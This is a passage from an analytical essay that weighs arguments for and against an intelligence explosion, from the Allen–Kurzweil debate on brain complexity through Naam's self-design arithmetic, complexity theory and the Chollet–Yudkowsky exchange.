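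The remaining route was to build AI from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought this research was nowhere near success, was not improving exponentially, and was also subject to the complexity brake. They did not think it avoided the need for neuroscience, because in their view such software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition".

The essay gave no measurements. AI Impacts objected that without comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI, readers cannot tell whether slow progress toward a distant goal will miss a particular date. The complexity brake is also hard to test. In *The Complexity Brake*, the economist Arnold Kling extended the idea to cancer and macroeconomics, and suggested that people make a lot of progress on some problems before the brake takes hold. But if the brake can start at any point, neither fast nor slow progress counts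 against it. A reader of Kling's post replied that the world had seemed hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it, and another answered that Newton had exposed complexity nobody knew was there. Both are right, because Newton's laws let astronomers predict the planets with much less effort and also gave physicists new problems for two centuries. Scientific knowledge can therefore grow more complex while scientists get better at using it.

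### Kurzweil's reply

The magazine published Kurzweil's reply on 19 October. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and seemed not to have read the book whose title he had borrowed. The longer extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) contain his main objections.

Kurzweil compared his law of accelerating returns with thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the pressure and temperature of the whole gas are predictable. He argued that individual inventions are similarly unpredictable, while the price and capacity of computing follow smooth curves. The comparison is weaker than it looks because gas laws depend on an enormous number of molecules that all keep obeying the same rules. Research projects are far fewer, they copy one another, and the easy discoveries get used up.

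Kurzweil had a better answer to the remark that trends hold until they don't. He argued, as he usually did, that new methods replace old ones, and added that engineers in the 1950s had looked for a replacement for vacuum tubes because the tubes were nearing their limit. Such replacements had happened often enough to make another plausible, though nothing guarantees that one will be ready. His 2005 book had also charted exponential improvement in brain scanning, and he expected scans to reveal how the brain's functional modules connect. He denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it, and his position here was closer to Allen's than either man suggested. He expected scientists to work out how each type of neuron behaves and how the modules process information, then use what they learned to design AI.

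Kurzweil disputed the claim that every circuit in the brain is different. He wrote that the brain's design would then take up hundreds of trillions of bytes, but that the design comes from the genome, which holds only tens of millions of bytes once repeated sequences are compressed. He concluded that the brain must be massively redundant, with about a billion pattern-recognising units in the cortex and billions of repeated patterns in the cerebellum.

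### A short recipe for a complicated brain

The arithmetic supports part of this. Giving each of the brain's 86 billion neurons its own number takes 37 bits per neuron, so listing the target of each of the roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 460 trillion bytes. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) describes an earlier dispute in which Kurzweil put the compressed genome at 50 million bytes, about one nine-millionth the size of that list. At that size, the genome has one bit for every 250,000 connections, so it cannot specify them one by one, and evolution cannot have refined each circuit separately.

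But a finished system can be far more complex than the process that produces it, as the biologist PZ Myers argued in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). He agreed that the cortex repeats similar elements, but wrote that each pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell there, is "as unique as a snowflake". The differences between these cells matter, and the genome does not specify them. Snowflakes are a good comparison because a few physical rules govern how ice crystals grow, but each flake's shape depends on the temperature and humidity it meets as it falls. Similarly, chance and experience add information to a brain as it develops.

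Kurzweil had already acknowledged this in *One Half an Argument*, an earlier essay on the website Edge. He wrote that the genome specifies processes that start with randomness and then organise themselves, and he estimated that the resulting wiring holds a million times more information than the genome. So he was right about the genome, and Allen and Greaves were right that the adult brain is enormously varied. Which of the two matters depends on the goal. Copying a particular person requires detailed knowledge of the finished brain. To make a new mind, it would be enough to find a process that works and let the result learn.

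Even then, a short recipe may be hard to find or read. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fits in a book, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to find it. The genome also works only inside a living cell, whose chemistry does much of the construction, and the count of 50 million bytes omits that chemistry. Skepticblog notes that Kurzweil and Myers agreed that nobody can work out the brain's design by studying the genome alone.

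### The premise that failed

Engineers went on to build AI with broad abilities without a detailed theory of the brain. Their artificial neural networks descend from a simplified model of the neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943. The historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine in *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that, as biology, the model is "complete rubbish". It was still good enough to build on. A language model starts with random connection strengths, and a training program repeatedly adjusts them to improve the network's predictions of the next word in a text. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion such adjustable numbers, and no engineer chose any of them individually. People designed a fairly simple process that used data and computing power to produce a complicated system.

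Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong to assume that human-level software requires a prior understanding of human cognition. They were right that hardware alone is not enough, since developers also had to find network designs and training methods that worked. But developers could find many of these by trial and error, and they still cannot explain much of what goes on inside the resulting networks. The comparison with birds also overlooked the possibility of building something without first understanding its natural counterpart, as engineers built aeroplanes without ever simulating the flight of a real bird.

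Kurzweil was also wrong about the method. He expected detailed knowledge of neurons and brain modules to guide AI, but it contributed little. However, his reply mentioned in passing that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions, and that AI systems, like brains, gain information by learning. Both were better objections than his calculation about the genome.

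Slow progress in neuroscience is now very weak evidence of when AI will reach a given level. This removes the main reason Allen and Greaves gave for thinking that human-level AI would not exist by 2045. It does not prove that human-level AI will exist by then, or that it already exists on a strict definition.

### What scientists understand of a nervous system in 2026

The brake might still apply to biology, where the aim is to understand a system that nobody designed. Neuroscientists do not yet fully understand any nervous system. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and scientists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Yet Christof Koch, while president of the brain institute that Allen founded, said that "we don't even understand the brain of a worm" (quoted in Magis Center's *The Human Brain*). The diagram shows which neurons connect, but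 scientists still cannot fully explain how they work together to produce the worm's behaviour.

The fruit fly is the most complex animal whose whole adult brain scientists have mapped. Its brain has almost 140,000 neurons and over 15 million connections, according to MRC LMB's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped*. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. Gregory Jefferis, one of the leaders of the fly project, said in UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* that a simulation also requires knowing how neurons turn one another on and off, and that reliable simulations will need many other kinds of data. Allen and Greaves had made the same point about the anatomy of birds.

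Researchers have made some progress in filling in the missing information. Jakob Macke, who helped build a model of the fly's visual system, told Michigan Public (2024) that a wiring map shows how signals could get from A to B but not which route they take. His team kept the real wiring and used machine learning to find plausible values for what the map left out. In 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a fly's wiring map to a simulated body. According to The Quantum Record's *The Brain in Higher Resolution*, the simulation covers only a few of the fly's senses and behaviours, and omits learning, hormones and internal states.

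The neuroscientist David Linden argued that understanding of the brain grows only linearly. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding*, replied that people might avoid this problem by copying a brain from a detailed enough scan without understanding it. The work on flies partly supports this. Modellers can reproduce some behaviour without a full theory, but they need a good deal of neuroscience to know which details to measure.

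The observation behind the brake has held up well, since each new map has revealed more for scientists to explain. Jain and Lichtman (2026) find it unsurprising that brains are poorly understood, because brains inherit their structure and then change it through experience, so a full account has to run from molecular biology to psychology. But this does not show that neuroscience is slowing down, and mapping did not become slower as brains became more complex. Between the worm in 1986 and the fly in 2024, the largest complete adult map grew about 460-fold, doubling roughly every four years. Two maps are as weak a basis for a trend as Nordmann's two measurements, though, and mapping a brain is not the same as understanding it.

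One reason is that AI now does much of the tracing. The Allen Institute credits it with a major role in MICrONS, a project that mapped a small piece of mouse brain together with its activity. The slow part is still done by people. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* reports that checking and labelling a fly brain takes years of human effort, which better software could reduce. In *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Allen's own institute now describes emulating a human brain as a matter of "when, not if", though probably a few decades away. The complexity brake is thus a reason to expect advances in biology to take increasing effort, as economists have found in several fields, but how fast a science moves also depends on how quickly its tools improve.

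### Lambert's brake on AI itself

In March 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert revived the complexity brake and applied it to building AI in *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter *Interconnects*. Unlike Allen, Lambert does not think human-level AI is far off. When a reader asked for his forecast, he said he thought artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most remote office work, had already arrived. He also accepts that AI is improving AI, and doubts only that this will become a runaway process.

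Lambert breaks recursive self-improvement into three assumptions. The loop must be closed, so that models can keep building better models. It must amplify itself, so that each model brings a larger improvement than the last. And it must continue without losing efficiency. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three, and calls the result "lossy", after data compression that discards some information. He predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

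Lambert took the complexity brake from Wikipedia, along with the claim that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. The patent claim is weak support, because patents vary greatly in value and the number of people who might have applied for one is a poor measure of research effort. Allen's reasoning about brains also doesn't automatically apply to AI. One of Kling's readers pointed out that engineers have ways of managing the complexity of hardware and software, whereas nature isn't organised for anyone's convenience. Lambert therefore needs evidence from AI development, and he offers three kinds of friction.

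**Automatable research is narrow.** AI agents are already good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a fixed test. But a model with a lower error is not always more useful, and the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging what the model could do before. Lambert says over 90 per cent of the difficulty of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. In an earlier essay, *State of play of AI progress*, he gave an example from Tülu 3, an open post-training project he worked on. A small set of examples meant to teach a model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He called this a lucky find, which nobody would have reached by trying to raise a single score. He also recalled that automated machine learning caused excitement during his doctorate but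 never changed his job.

The best reply is in a comment under that essay, from a reader who thinks a rapid software-only explosion is likely. *AI 2027*, the forecast Lambert was criticising, does not claim that narrow optimisation is enough. In its forecast, AI automates coding first, and getting from there to AI that does all of AI research better than people, including the messy parts, would take humans about five years without AI's help. Developers could also train research judgement directly, by rewarding a model when its idea improves a small training run or when it correctly predicts an experiment's result. The reader admitted that success at small scale might not transfer to large models, and that how hard this step will be is an open question.

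Events have since weakened one of Lambert's related claims. In April 2025 he expected that no AI would be intelligent enough within a few years to cause seismic shifts in a field, and a year later he doubted that models would soon go beyond combining what they know. The 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 were such a shift. However, mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof easily. Another reader asked whether most AI research could eventually be turned into tasks as easy to check. If it can, this friction largely disappears, but checking an idea with a large training run is expensive.

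A data centre may run 10,000 AI agents, but copies of one model tend to produce the same solutions. If each attempt at a problem has a 2 per cent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A hundred identical attempts still have only a 2 per cent chance. Lambert thinks real agents are too similar to get the full benefit of working in parallel. Agents also need somebody to direct them, and although a researcher can use three or four well, few people could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day.

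He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share *p* of the work can be split among *n* workers, and the rest must happen in sequence, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

If 80 per cent of the work can be divided among agents, ten agents finish it 3.6 times as fast as one, a hundred 4.8 times as fast, and 10,000 just under 5 times as fast.

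The best answer is that the sequential part of the work need not stay the same. A reader of the 2026 essay asked whether the friction was built in or was "just today's bottleneck". If AI can take over the supervision, people no longer hold up the work, and an AI that thinks faster also speeds up the steps that cannot be divided. *AI 2027* already allows for heavy losses, since it assumes 200,000 copies, each working at 40 times human speed, but expects them to accelerate research only about 25-fold. By Amdahl's law, however, even a 25-fold acceleration requires that no more than 4 per cent of the original work still takes as long as before. Experiments that need weeks of computing could easily exceed that share, whether people or AI design them.

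**People still allocate the resources.** AI companies must divide scarce computing power between research and paying customers, and managers argue over which projects deserve it. Lambert thinks they are unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth of it to AI systems doing research on their own. He admits this friction is not large but expects it never to go away.

The reader who defended *AI 2027* thought this argument was strange if the AI researchers were making very fast progress. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance was already falling 9- to 40-fold each year. If AI researchers could make it fall much faster, they would save more computing power than they used, so companies in a race would have every reason to give them more. This reasoning about incentives is convincing, but it assumes the fast progress that Lambert doubts. The reader also conceded that companies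 were not putting all their computing power into research, which was some evidence that the returns were limited, at least before full automation.

Friction alone would not make progress linear. Suppose that each round of self-improvement would double the speed of research, but friction always destroys half of the gain. Speed still grows exponentially, by 50 per cent a round, though after ten rounds research is 58 times faster instead of 1,024 times. For speed to grow linearly, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, the gains have to shrink from 100 per cent to 50 and then to 33, so friction must destroy a larger share every round. Lambert's reason to expect this is that leading models need more and more training stages and tools, and each new layer makes a smaller difference. His evidence is mainly his own experience of the work, and the figures AI companies released later in 2026 are a more direct test.

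## Ramez Naam, 2014: is each smarter mind harder to design?

Lambert expects the gains from self-improvement to shrink because AI development is messy. Twelve years earlier, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Ramez Naam argued that they would shrink even if development went smoothly, because a smarter mind is harder to design. He accepted that people could build minds more intelligent than their own, but denied that this would lead to a "hard takeoff", in which each AI designs a better one faster than it was itself designed, until each step takes less than a second.

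Naam reasoned that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. Computing power per dollar had grown by a factor of trillions since chemists first used computers in the 1950s, but chemists still could not calculate exactly how a molecule with more than a few electrons behaves. They used approximations instead, and even the fastest and least accurate of these took time proportional to the square of the problem's size. Naam asked what would follow if designing a mind got harder in a similar way.

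### The arithmetic of smarter designers

If the human team's intelligence is 1 and the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team can manage a design twice as difficult. It can therefore design a mind of intelligence 1.41, the square root of 2, which is only about 70 per cent of its own. "That's not escape velocity," Naam wrote in the 2014 version, as the essayist Gwern quotes it in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The next mind would have an intelligence of 1.19, and each later one would be less intelligent than the last.

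If difficulty grows in proportion to intelligence, the AI of intelligence 2 designs another AI of intelligence 2, which is the break-even point. If difficulty grows more slowly, say as the square root of intelligence, it designs a mind of intelligence 4, which designs one of 16.

By this version's own rule, a team of intelligence 1 can design only a mind of intelligence 1, yet the example begins after the team has built a mind of 2. Gwern also pointed out that an AI could always copy itself, so it never has to settle for 70 per cent.

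Naam's sequel, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, starts from a mind of intelligence 1 that can design a mind of intelligence 2. Under the square rule, designing that second mind has a difficulty of 4. If intelligence 1 can handle a difficulty of 4, intelligence 2 can handle 8, and the square root of 8 is 2.83. The second AI is therefore about 40 per cent more intelligent than the first. The third reaches 3.36, a gain of 19 per cent, and the series approaches 4 but never passes it. Naam later changed the figures in the first essay.

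The same calculation works for other rules. If difficulty grows as intelligence to the power *k*, each AI of intelligence *I* designs one of intelligence 2 × *I*^(1/*k*). For any *k* above 1, intelligence levels off at 2^(*k*/(*k* − 1)).

| Power *k* | First AI | Second | Third | Fourth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 4.3 | 10.2 | 26.3 | none |
| 1 (linear) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | none |
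| 1.1 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 11.2 | 2,048 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 8 |
| 2 (square) | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 3 (cube) | 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway. That is correct if a runaway means growth without limit, but with a power of 1.1 the series ends at about two thousand times the intelligence of the whole founding team. The limit also depends on the size of the first jump. If the team could build a mind ten times as intelligent as itself, the series under the square rule would stop at 100 times the team's intelligence instead of 4. Naam had no measurement of either the power or the first jump. He borrowed the square from chemistry by analogy, which is not evidence of how hard it is to design a mind.

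### Slowing down or stopping

The levelling off also depends on giving every designer the same time and computing power. Suppose instead that each AI may work for as long as it needs. Under the square rule, designing a mind of intelligence 4 takes four times as much work as designing one of intelligence 2. The designer is twice as able, so the job takes twice as long. The next doubling takes twice as long again. Intelligence reaches 2 after one period, 4 after three, 8 after seven and 16 after fifteen. It keeps growing indefinitely, but linearly rather than explosively.

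The essay *Why AI may not foom* puts the break-even point where each doubling takes about twice as much effort as the one before. Doublings then come at a steady pace. If each takes more effort than that, growth is slower than exponential.

Gwern makes a similar objection about computing power. Naam asked how much intelligence a fixed amount of computation could add, but one can also ask how much computation the next doubling of intelligence needs. Under the square rule, an AI that doubles its hardware every generation can keep doubling its intelligence at regular intervals. Naam's model is therefore more useful against a software intelligence explosion than against one in which AI can buy or build many more chips.

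Naam's best evidence was that Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then ran the software for designing the next ones. This feedback loop helped drive Moore's law, but the doubling time stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that a company can improve its own tools for decades without a takeoff. It is weaker evidence about AI, because better chips did not make Intel's engineers more intelligent, and people remained a slow part of the loop.

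### Hertling's choice of numbers

The science-fiction writer William Hertling compared the dispute to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several quantities that nobody knows well. He said that other plausible values would put the Singularity sooner, but did not claim that Naam was wrong.

Hertling also argued that there would be no hard takeoff, but for a different reason. Suppose the first human-level AI needs 10,000 computers and wants to test 1,000 ideas for improving itself. If each idea takes 10 hours of training and 2 hours of tests, testing them one at a time would take 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years. The AI could not test many ideas at once because it would already be using all its computers.

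Hertling disagreed with Naam about what happens next. With Moore's law, an AI that needs 10,000 computers will need about 100 after ten years and one after twenty. By then there could be many such AIs, or one could run 10,000 times faster. Hertling called this a soft takeoff, and thought it should be called a Singularity because people couldn't predict or control the result.

Naam used the word "Singularity" more strictly. In their debate, *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* (Dvorsky and Naam), the journalist George Dvorsky said that nobody was claiming infinity, only a very high value in a fairly short time. Naam answered that people who don't mean infinity should stop using the word, and Dvorsky agreed that it was time to retire it. Hertling's soft takeoff could happen even if Naam's arithmetic is right, because it needs many copies of one design, not an endless series of better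 ones.

Naam also expected little work on human-like AI, by which he meant sentient machines, because he thought companies had no reason to build products with opinions of their own. Hertling, who was right about the incentives, answered that useful agents need goals and initiative, and that billions of dollars were already going into general AI.

### Walsh on speed and self-improvement

Hertling counted a 10,000-fold increase in speed as a great gain in intelligence. Walsh doubted that greater speed means greater intelligence and, adapting an idea of Vinge's, wrote that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. That is a good reply to anyone who expects faster chips alone to produce intelligence, but a weaker one to Hertling, who started with an AI that could already do human work.

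Walsh's "meta-intelligence" objection is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. By 2016 deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but people, rather than speech recognisers, had made all the advances in the deep learning algorithms. Humans also find it much easier to learn a task than to learn how to learn better, and average raw scores on intelligence tests rose only slowly over a century.

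Naam's sequel avoids this objection by defining intelligence as the ability to do AI research. The definition makes the arithmetic possible, but the numbers in the table may not describe intelligence in any other sense. Walsh's example is also out of date, because some AI systems can now write programs and run experiments, and even Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI. But the objection still holds in part, because a large improvement at other tasks may bring only a small improvement at AI research.

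He also saw no reason why runaway growth should begin at human-level intelligence. People can design machines, but that doesn't mean they can design one good enough to start such growth. Naam's model has no special threshold at the human level either.

### Computational complexity as a ceiling

Naam's square rule is an example of polynomial time, in which the work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists usually consider such problems manageable. In exponential time, each additional item multiplies the work. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second can try every setting of 30 on-off switches in about a second, but 60 switches would take 36 years and 90 would take 39 billion years.

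A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would also give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check. The best-known example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem. Naam told Dvorsky that with these problems, "exponentially more computing power gets you something like linear progress". In the example with the switches, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more.

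Critics inferred that complexity would cap intelligence. Planning, proving theorems and designing minds may all contain problems so hard that a vastly more powerful machine would solve only slightly larger versions of them. Walsh added that some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case, however fast the computer. But he conceded that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, and that much of AI consists of finding shortcuts that usually work.

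Gwern bases a general reply on that concession. A problem is hard in the worst case if no fast method solves every example of it, even if most examples are easy. Programs routinely solve enormous logic puzzles from logistics and software checking, and people have found exact solutions to travelling salesman problems with as many as 85,900 cities.

Approximate answers are also often good enough. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length. Eliminating the last fraction of a per cent may take an astronomical amount of computation, but a delivery company would gain almost nothing from it.

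Gwern's remaining reply is that a small advantage can be decisive, especially when it accumulates. Ratings suggest that the best chess program of 2016 would score about 94 per cent of the points against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8 per cent of the time. The difficulty of chess explodes with the number of moves, yet machines have still moved well beyond the human level. In a passage Gwern quotes, Aaronson wrote that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP-hard problems quickly, as long as their imperfect shortcuts were better than ours.

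These replies refute the claim that complexity keeps AI close to human ability, but they are much weaker against Naam's claim about takeoff. An AI could beat people at everything and still need longer for each improvement to itself than for the last. Gwern thinks this matters little, since an AI that stopped improving well above the human level would transform the world anyway.

### Protein folding after AlphaFold

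Naam named protein folding as one of the problems that stayed hard despite decades of faster computers. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Even in simplified mathematical models, finding the fold with the lowest energy is NP-hard.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google's DeepMind laboratory, predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. Two years later DeepMind published predictions for about 200 million proteins. AlphaFold learned patterns from about 170,000 structures that scientists had already measured, and from comparing related proteins across species. It did not solve the equations of quantum mechanics or search through all possible folds.

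This strongly supports Gwern's point about worst cases. Evolution favours proteins that fold reliably, so natural proteins are not a random sample of possible chains. A system that learns their patterns can therefore avoid most of the hard computation. Exact simulation is impractical, as Naam said, but predicting shapes turned out not to require it.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but not how the protein folds into it, and it is much less reliable for proteins that are flexible or have no fixed shape. It also does not solve the other two problems on Naam's list, simulating how a drug behaves inside the body and creating new materials by computer. And it depended on decades of laboratory measurements, so it is not an example of intelligence replacing experiments.

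### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI overturned an assumption about hard problems, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Under the hypothesis, every method for 3-SAT would need, in the worst case, a time of at least 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero, so the exponent would grow in proportion to the number of variables.

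An OpenAI model found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than that. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both companies also produced proofs that a computer can check.

The complexity theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch (2026) explain the consequences in their blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Those arguments no longer work, although their conclusions may still be true. The new method gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem, which Naam's sequel had used as an example of exponential difficulty. It also leaves P versus NP open. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would prove that P equals NP, but the new method is still slower than any polynomial.

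The claimed refutation has almost no practical effect. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. Existing programs for such problems use shortcuts that work well on typical cases, and Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, expect the new method never to beat these programs. They also write that, apart from codebreaking, they are running out of real problems for which anyone would still need P to equal NP. That further supports Gwern, but it has little to do with the refutation.

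The result matters more as a warning about how people judge what is impossible. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow and Gasarch thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove such assumptions in the near future. People often believe in limits of this kind because many have tried to beat them and failed. A draft included in Fortnow and Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), written two years earlier, called these failures worth noting but "not mathematical evidence". They are especially weak evidence about minds that search better than people do. Gwern had noted that some limits rest on conjectures that might be false, and listed this among the ways round complexity.

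A proved limit is different, because no amount of intelligence can get round it. AI has begun to prove such limits too. The school method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps, and in October an OpenAI model cut the exponent to 2.25. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) report in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* that in November OpenAI proved 2.25 is the best possible exponent for arithmetic circuits, the standard model of such calculations. Neural networks spend most of their computing time on this operation, so the theorem limits something AI depends on. But it does not limit how few of these multiplications a better-designed network might need.

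## François Chollet, 2012 and 2017: is intelligence something that can explode?

In Naam's arithmetic, intelligence is a number that a good enough designer can double. François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, thinks this misunderstands what intelligence is. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) wrote that an intelligence explosion made no sense to him given the definition of intelligence, but he argued instead from the record of science, which he considered enough to refute the idea. He returned to the definition in a second essay in 2017.

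### Linear progress from exponential effort

Chollet wrote that science advances at a steady pace when seen from inside any field he knew. Yet the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, and grew roughly tenfold in 50 years in the twentieth century. Computers were a million times faster than in 1960, but he thought the stock of algorithms was only a few times better. Physicists also didn't understand physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940. He concluded that each discovery makes the next one harder, and that the growing number of researchers only offsets the added difficulty.

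He illustrated the idea with a small simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, and each has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 points of effort each, and pick whichever remaining discoveries bring them the most impact. Over 100 runs, the first researcher contributed 801 points of impact on average, the second 310 and the third 246.

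Chollet called this an exponential decline and applied it to an AI that does AI research. Each discovery speeds up the AI's work but is worth only a fixed fraction of the one before. If each is worth half as much, all of them together are worth only twice the first. The AI's speed therefore levels off while each discovery is still worth less than the last, so progress slows towards zero.

But the decline in the simulation is not exponential. If each result were a fixed fraction of the one before, 801 and 310 would be followed by 120, not 246. Working out Chollet's set-up on paper shows that total impact grows roughly as the square root of total effort, as long as discoveries that take little effort remain. That rule gives 816, 338 and 260 for the first three researchers, close to his results, and about 104 for the sixteenth. An exponential decline at the rate between his second and third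 researchers would leave the sixteenth with only 12.

Under a square-root rule, an AI whose speed grows in proportion to its knowledge advances at a constant rate until the field runs out. Naam's square rule implies the same when each AI may take as long as it needs. So the simulation supports Chollet's claim that there would be no explosion, but not his claim that the AI would soon stop advancing.

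Chollet admitted that he had no data, and told readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog". Economists have since measured falling research productivity in several fields, which supports his general idea. He also conceded that progress could look exponential at first if enough big discoveries remain. This is a large concession because nobody knows how many discoveries about AI remain. If AI far surpassed human ability in that early phase, most believers in the Singularity would call it an intelligence explosion, whatever happened afterwards.

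Whether progress is linear also depends on how it is measured. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. There is no agreed unit for measuring how well we understand physics, so Chollet's description of its progress as linear was an impression.

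### Yudkowsky's reply to the second essay

In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued that all intelligence is specialised and depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone achieves little. He added that civilisation as a whole designs AI, and that it has long been improving itself without exploding. Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted and answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

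To show that no intelligence is general, Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that we don't face all possible problems, only those of one fairly orderly world. He used a coin as an example. If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, the next flip would be 50–50 even after a thousand heads, and nobody could learn anything. But real coins can be biased, and a simple rule, due to Laplace, copes with any bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the chance of heads at

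(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, this rule puts the probability of heads at about two thirds. People are more general learners than it is, because they also notice when heads and tails alternate. A machine could be more general than people.

Yudkowsky clearly has the better argument here. Chollet had asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. But if the theorem prevented machines from being more general than people, it would also prevent people from being more general than octopuses, and people's ability to reach and walk on the Moon shows that they are.

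Chollet's argument about culture is stronger. He wrote that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language, and that a clever person born 10,000 years ago would have had little use for their intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that evolution relies on whatever is always present. For example, the visual part of the brain needs light in childhood to develop properly, but we can't infer from this how much of its design comes from the light. He also pointed to the Go program AlphaGo, which started from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none and taught itself in three days to play far better than any human.

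Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can easily practise against itself, but most of the world isn't like that. The AI systems that later acquired broad abilities learned from an enormous amount of human writing, as Chollet would have expected. But they absorbed it in months, and every copy then had it, whereas each child has to start again. Chollet was right that intelligence needs culture, but that need has slowed machines much less than his argument suggested.

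He also argued that if the brain were what mattered, people with extraordinary IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all nearly alike. Einstein's was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster, so we can infer little about the limits of machines from the limits of human genius. The smartest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that doesn't mean no human can reach the Moon.

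That refutes the inference from geniuses, but the comparison with chimpanzees also supports Chollet. People had brains much like ours for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a rocket, and they needed writing, mathematics and industry first. A better brain made this progress possible, but it was still slow. Yudkowsky must also show that machines could go through a similar process much faster. He asked why a more powerful intelligence couldn't run "much faster" through the opportunities that each technology opens for the next, but he didn't show that it could.

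Chollet next argued that no single person can build an AI more intelligent than themselves, that only civilisation can, and that the same will be true of each AI. Yudkowsky answered that thousands of people had worked out how to play chess and Go, and single programs had overtaken them all. Garry Kasparov once beat a team of thousands who coordinated their moves online, which suggests that people combine their thinking inefficiently. These examples are only games. Chollet's step from people to AI is also weak because a company can run thousands of copies of an AI, so "one AI" can do the work of a large research organisation.

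Chollet overstated a good point about bottlenecks. He wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but their computers stayed the same, and guessed that progress might be 50 times faster. There is now some evidence against Chollet's "never". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports a 2026 estimate by the evaluator METR that AI assistance had already sped up progress at the AI company Anthropic. But Yudkowsky himself assumed that bottlenecks would waste 95 per cent of the extra speed. By Amdahl's law, even a 50-fold gain would require that less than 2 per cent of the work still ran at its old pace.

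In the last exchange, Chollet claimed that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor in each period. Yudkowsky pointed out that world economic output has grown in roughly this way for a long time, so the claim is false. This doesn't show that AI will explode, because an economy that grows by a few per cent a year isn't exploding. Yudkowsky thought the speed of a feedback loop was what mattered, and that one inside a computer could run much faster than one that passes through factories and schools.

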